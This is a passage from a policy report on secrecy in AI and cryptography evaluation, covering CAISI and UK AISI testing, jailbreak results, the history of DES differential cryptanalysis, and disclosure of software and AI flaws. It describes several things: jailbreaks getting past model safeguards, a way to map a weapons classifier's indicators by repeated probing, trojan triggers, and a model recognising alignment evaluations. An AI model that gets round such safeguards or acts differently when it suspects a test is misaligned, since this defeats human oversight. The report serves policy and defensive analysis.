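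The White House finished the program's framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus found very little in those pages. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

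The NSA has good reasons to hide the test tasks. A company that knew them could train its model to stay just below the threshold, and some tasks might reveal the agency's own hacking methods or unpatched flaws. These reasons apply much less to a general description of which skills the benchmark covers and how the agency checks its results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as the ones run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would probably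 be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting a conclusion the Pentagon wanted.

### Detailed reports on Chinese models

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products.

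The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. In July the center released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the British government's testers. Its releases on the NIST website also include an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, as well as advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The center is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. These releases concern Chinese models or general methods, and no new report on an American model appears to have come out since the reported pause.

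The center's reports on Chinese models contain results that other researchers can use. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

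Other reports compare models' overall ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated that model the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release in November 2025, but behind the leading American models. CAISI later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

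Many of these models have open weights, so a university can download one and repeat the tests. Publishing the results also reveals no American company's secrets. But the center has become less open about propaganda and censorship. Khanna complained in August that its latest evaluations no longer covered them, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the center to study both and publish "as appropriate".

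### Tests known from a company's account

The center once published detailed results on American models too. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the British institute before the companies released them, and published reports on both models in late 2024.

A more recent test is public only because Anthropic mentioned it during the June 2026 dispute over export controls on two Claude models. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, quoted the company as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

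Unlike the DeepSeek report, Anthropic's sentence does not give a success rate, a type of attack or a comparison with other models, so a reader cannot tell how long the researchers tried or how often they succeeded. Anthropic also had an interest in quoting the most favorable judgment. The center does not appear to have published its own findings, which might include reservations that the company left out.

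Companies sometimes reveal more about this testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave American and British government testers access to its systems at several stages of development, and discusses weaknesses the testers found. Other developers can look for similar problems in their own models, but Anthropic chose which weaknesses to describe.

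GAO, the congressional auditor, has published much less flattering findings. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the models' safeguards, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). These findings do not necessarily contradict what CAISI's researchers reportedly told Anthropic. The two teams may have tested different versions of Claude, and safeguards can be strong against one kind of request and weak against another. Outsiders would need CAISI's report to determine whether the results conflict.

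### The British institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has ties to British intelligence services but still publishes findings on American models. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the institute. The institute also published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.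 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The NSA's classified benchmark is supposed to measure the same general ability. The British report shows that a government body can publish overall scores without revealing the answers to its tests. A score of 22 out of 32 steps would help a bank judge how soon it needs better defenses without helping a criminal break into that bank. UK AISI has also published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from separate tests of individual skills and of complete attacks on simulated networks.

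The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better, so this result casts doubt on other people's behavioral tests, including secret ones. If the institute had kept the result private, civilian researchers could have gone on trusting tests that the model recognizes.

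When the institute set out its approach to evaluations in early 2024, it planned to release selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. It also planned to keep detailed methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It does not appear to have published criteria precise enough for an outsider to predict what it will withhold. Readers cannot count the tests it has kept private, so its record may look more open than it is. Its larger budget probably also helps it publish, since preparing a secret or commercially sensitive test for publication takes staff time.

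### Protection that outsiders cannot test

The nuclear classifier is a good example of a product that puts secret knowledge to civilian use. NNSA's experts know things that Anthropic's staff are not allowed to learn, and the classifier applies some of the experts' judgment to real conversations. If it stops someone from getting help with a weapon, the public benefits without anyone needing a clearance, whereas a classified report on the same danger would do much less for civilians.

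The classifier gives civilian researchers protection, but they cannot learn from it why one question is more dangerous than another, so they cannot apply the lesson to a different model. People outside NNSA and Anthropic also have little chance of finding any blind spot in the classifier before a malicious user does.

Opening the classifier to everyone would create a different risk. Someone could submit thousands of versions of a conversation, changing one detail each time, and record which changes triggered a flag. The results could reveal part of the indicator list, perhaps including the technical details that NNSA considers most important. If Anthropic published the weights, people could do this on their own computers without anyone noticing.

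TrojAI's contest, with its hidden test models and public scores, suggests a safer way to test such classifiers. AI companies could submit theirs to a national laboratory that had no part in writing the indicators. The laboratory would run them on secret conversations, including disguised ones, and publish how many weapons questions each one missed. A limit on submissions would make it hard to reconstruct the indicators. The public would still have to trust the laboratory's choice of conversations, but would no longer have to rely on each company's own figures.

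Testing for false alarms does not require secret knowledge. University nuclear engineers could write 3,000 harmless questions based on coursework, medicine and the news, and Anthropic could report how many the classifier flags. If it flagged none, researchers could be fairly confident that its false-alarm rate on such questions is at most about 0.1%. The evidence from 85 benign prompts supports an upper limit of about 3.5%.

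## Cryptography and software flaws: earlier disputes over secret findings

When DARPA released GARD's tools in 2021, program manager Bruce Draper said the program was "taking a page from cryptography", a field that now improves its codes and ciphers by letting outsiders attack them. But IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) kept one of the field's most powerful attacks secret from the mid-1970s until academics published it in 1990. US agencies still withhold some of the software flaws they find, and in December 2026 two AI companies withheld the details of weaknesses in widely used encryption.

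### An attack that IBM knew in 1974

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA gave IBM technical advice. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES and admitted to strong opinions about it, explained those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

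DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. An attacker cannot follow a single message through the rounds for long, because unknown key bits enter every S-box.

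Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by comparing two messages. Suppose bits a from one message and bits b from the other reach the same S-box, each combined with the same key bits k. The difference between the two inputs is:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key. S-boxes also turn some input differences into certain output differences more often than would happen by chance. In Coppersmith's example, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two pairs. But only eight occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 is right a quarter of the time.

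The attacker combines many such bets to predict how a difference will change from round to round. The attacker then gets the target's machine to encrypt a huge number of message pairs with the right starting difference. If a pair's encrypted messages differ as predicted, the difference probably also changed as predicted in each round, and the attacker can use the pair to work out some bits of the key.

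IBM's team called this the "T attack" and designed DES to resist it. They chose S-boxes on which no bet succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and connected them so that an attacker must win an average of at least 1.6 bets per round. An attacker can skip some rounds at the beginning and end, but the other 12 still require about 19 bets. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning them all is at most about 1 in 4^19, or 1 in 275 billion.

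Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found differential attacks on DES. The best of them needs about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, or more than 1,200 terabytes of data, all encrypted on the target's machine. Trying every key takes up to 7.2 × 10^16 encryptions, but the attacker can run them on any computer. Coppersmith considered the differential attack infeasible in practice.

His paper gives most of these dates:

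| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | IBM's team knows the attack and designs DES to resist it |
| 1977 | The US government adopts DES without publishing the design reasons |
| 1988 | Bert den Boer uses some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Biham and Shamir start studying the method |
| 1989 | Shamir demonstrates an attack on a shortened DES without explaining the technique |
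| 1990 | Sean Murphy publishes the method in an attack on FEAL, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon follow |
| 1994 | Coppersmith publishes IBM's design criteria |

### What the secrecy protected and what it cost

According to Coppersmith, IBM withheld its reasons after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and weakened the American advantage in cryptography. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that the NSA asked for the secrecy. It also quotes Walter Tuchman of the IBM team, who said the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes.

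The secrecy may have helped the NSA read messages encrypted with ciphers whose designers did not know about the attack. No public record appears to show how many such messages it read, so outsiders cannot weigh this benefit against the harms.

The secrecy did little harm to people who used DES, because IBM had built a defense against this kind of attack into the standard. Users of Claude similarly benefit from nuclear secrets in Anthropic's classifier without learning them. Designers of other ciphers were worse off. NTT's FEAL was vulnerable to the attack in 1988, 14 years after IBM's team had learned to defend against it.

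The secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Many people suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a "trap door" for the NSA. An older version of *Data Encryption Standard* recounts that Biham and Shamir's work eased some of these suspicions, because the S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random ones would have. The design was sound, but outsiders had no good way to confirm this for more than a decade.

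This history only partly supports Draper's comparison. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a short key, which users can replace if it leaks. An AI model has no such key, so someone who learns how to fool it can keep doing so until a developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard. Cryptographers also improve ciphers by inventing new attacks, which GARD's own teams were not allowed to do. The comparison is a good argument for publishing defenses and testing tools such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but a weaker one for publishing a working attack on a model people already depend on.

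### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

University research on cryptography grew quickly in the second half of the 1970s, and the NSA worried about what academics would publish. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional engineering society that papers at its meetings might violate export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement with universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or not publish it, but the author could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented.

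Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which reportedly objected to only a few. That review was a much lighter burden than the Pentagon's disclosure clause, which bars contractors from publishing without written approval.

The arrangement was less useful for keeping a discovery secret, since it depended on American authors who were willing to cooperate, and Biham and Shamir worked in Israel. In 1989 Xerox did cooperate, agreeing at the NSA's request not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. During the 1990s the dispute moved to export licensing and the courts, as in Bernstein's case.

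### The findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings concern what AI can do and did not come from defense-funded assurance work, but they show how companies and the government now handle a dangerous discovery.

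The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users must switch to different algorithms. The companies say that the government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, and that the public faces no immediate threat. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

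Anthropic had treated another cryptographic finding differently. On November 30 it published AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum algorithms. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explained that the new attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten deployed systems. Cryptographers could therefore study it with little risk to anyone's data.

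*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the withheld findings had been the subject of private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

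On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. The reports and the NSA's account could both be accurate if another part of the administration made the request, but no public document appears to settle the matter.

The government may have relied on persuasion because it has limited power to classify such findings. The executive order on classification does not ordinarily cover research that an AI company does for itself.

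Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that people should trust a cipher because it has survived serious attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

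The history of differential cryptanalysis supports her first argument, because researchers outside the United States did rediscover the method. But it took them until about 1990, which gave the NSA an advantage of up to 16 years. A similar secret would probably not last as long now, since Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately. Their experience is limited evidence of how soon others will catch up, because few organizations have such capable models.

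The best argument for pausing the research is that it would leave no new result to steal. A pause of a few months could help if foreign researchers are further behind than that and banks, hospitals and governments use the time to change their encryption. But it would delay finding out which other algorithms they need to replace.

### How US agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws

Government agencies face a similar choice when they find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. They can report it so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to hack into foreign systems. The US government makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it created in 2010.

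Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts how the process became public in 2014. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned toward disclosure. But agencies had not followed it properly between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that the NSA had reviewed the flaws it found without bringing them to the National Security Council.

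The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, which include the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. They have five days to explain how disclosing or withholding the flaw would affect their work, and they vote if they cannot agree.

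If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to report it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw. The board can also inform only selected organizations or limit how agencies may use the flaw. Nobody from outside the government takes part in the process.

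One criterion is the risk to the public and to critical infrastructure. Katie Moussouris, a security executive formerly at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for estimating this risk. Even Microsoft often cannot tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain a particular piece of its code.

Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They must still report it to the board's chair, but a seller can use a nondisclosure agreement to keep a flaw out of the review.

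The only published count appears to be for fiscal 2023. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also requires the appendix to give the number of flaws that makers are known to have patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

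Officials have previously claimed that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that was true of new submissions in 2023, agencies submitted at most 32 and withheld no more than three. That year, however, the board also disclosed 10 flaws it had previously withheld. At three a year, those would have taken more than three years to accumulate, so it probably withheld more in some earlier years. These figures also exclude flaws that agencies bought under nondisclosure agreements, so they are a poor measure of how many the government holds.

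### Whether the process could cover AI models

The charter covers newly discovered flaws in "information systems and technologies", a phrase broad enough to include an AI model. The board also reviews flaws that government contractors discover. If SABER's red team found a weakness in driving software that a company also sells to farmers, the process could lead the government to tell the company about it. There is no public evidence that the board has reviewed a flaw in an AI model, or that DARPA would submit one.

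The process would work best for a model that one company runs on its own computers. An agency that found a jailbreak could report it to the company, which could change the model for every user. An open-weight model is much harder to fix because its developer can release a new version but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or the models they have built from them.

The board would also have to decide what counts as a single flaw. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identify 31 classes of weakness, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. Many arise from the training data or from how a model learns. Hundreds of prompts may exploit the same weakness, and a fix that blocks one may leave the others working.

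The volume of reports could also be a problem. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI is already changing how quickly people discover and exploit software flaws. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argues that the growing volume requires changes to the process. A board whose members discuss and vote on each flaw may manage a few dozen a year but not thousands.

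Even if the agency decides to disclose a flaw, civilian safety researchers may not benefit. The agency may report it only to the developer, which can fix it without publishing anything. Researchers would then have no chance to check whether other models have the same weakness.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Outside researchers also need a way to report the flaws they find. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it affects. The shared system matters because a jailbreak for one company's model may work on another's.

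Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, as of August 2026, researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. They want AI companies to adopt the kind of disclosure system that people in cybersecurity built decades ago. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so private reporting followed by publication could protect users and still inform other researchers.

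Other plans deal with ordinary software flaws that AI helps people find. The US government's Gold Eagle program is supposed to coordinate the response to them. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the program's promises overblown but thought it could help organizations decide what to fix first. OpenAI has a five-stage plan based on its experience with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Under this plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Neither plan would do much about a trojan in a model, which may have no maintainer able to repair it.

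### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without good reason to think it applies to AI. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defense is possible and whether attackers would make the same discovery on their own.

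Both factors favor publishing a flaw in software that people can patch. Suppose 1,000 companies use a vulnerable program, and a researcher publishes the flaw with a patch. Each month, half of the companies still at risk install the patch. Attackers have 1,000 targets in the first month, 500 in the second and so on, for a total of about 2,000 company-months of exposure.

If the researcher keeps quiet for seven years, and attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding the flaw on their own, the expected exposure is roughly 28,000 company-months. Secrecy results in less expected exposure only if the monthly chance is below about 0.06%. A chance that low becomes less likely as AI makes flaws easier to find. The calculation treats every month of exposure as equally harmful, so a flaw that attackers could use to shut down hospitals in a single day would justify more time for private repairs.

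The person who planted a trojan knows its trigger from the start, so secrecy cannot protect users from that attacker. Publishing the trigger would let everyone else use it too. TrojAI's testers found that nobody can reliably remove a trojan, so users may have no patch to install. If the 1,000 companies keep using the model for seven years, publication would expose them to every other attacker for a total of 84,000 company-months.

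The companies can still protect themselves by replacing the model. If they replace it as quickly as they would install a patch, exposure falls to 2,000 company-months again, even though the trigger is public. Publication therefore makes much more sense for a model that has good substitutes than for one built into equipment that takes years to update.

A researcher could also name the trojaned model without revealing the trigger. Users would know to stop relying on the model, and most attackers would not immediately know how to exploit it. Some attackers might reconstruct the trigger with the inversion methods that TrojAI's researchers published, so the protection would be temporary.

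Discovering that a detector misses certain trojans is more like finding a flaw in patchable software. Attackers could use the discovery to design trojans that evade detection, but developers can improve the detector and rerun it on their existing models without repairing the models first.
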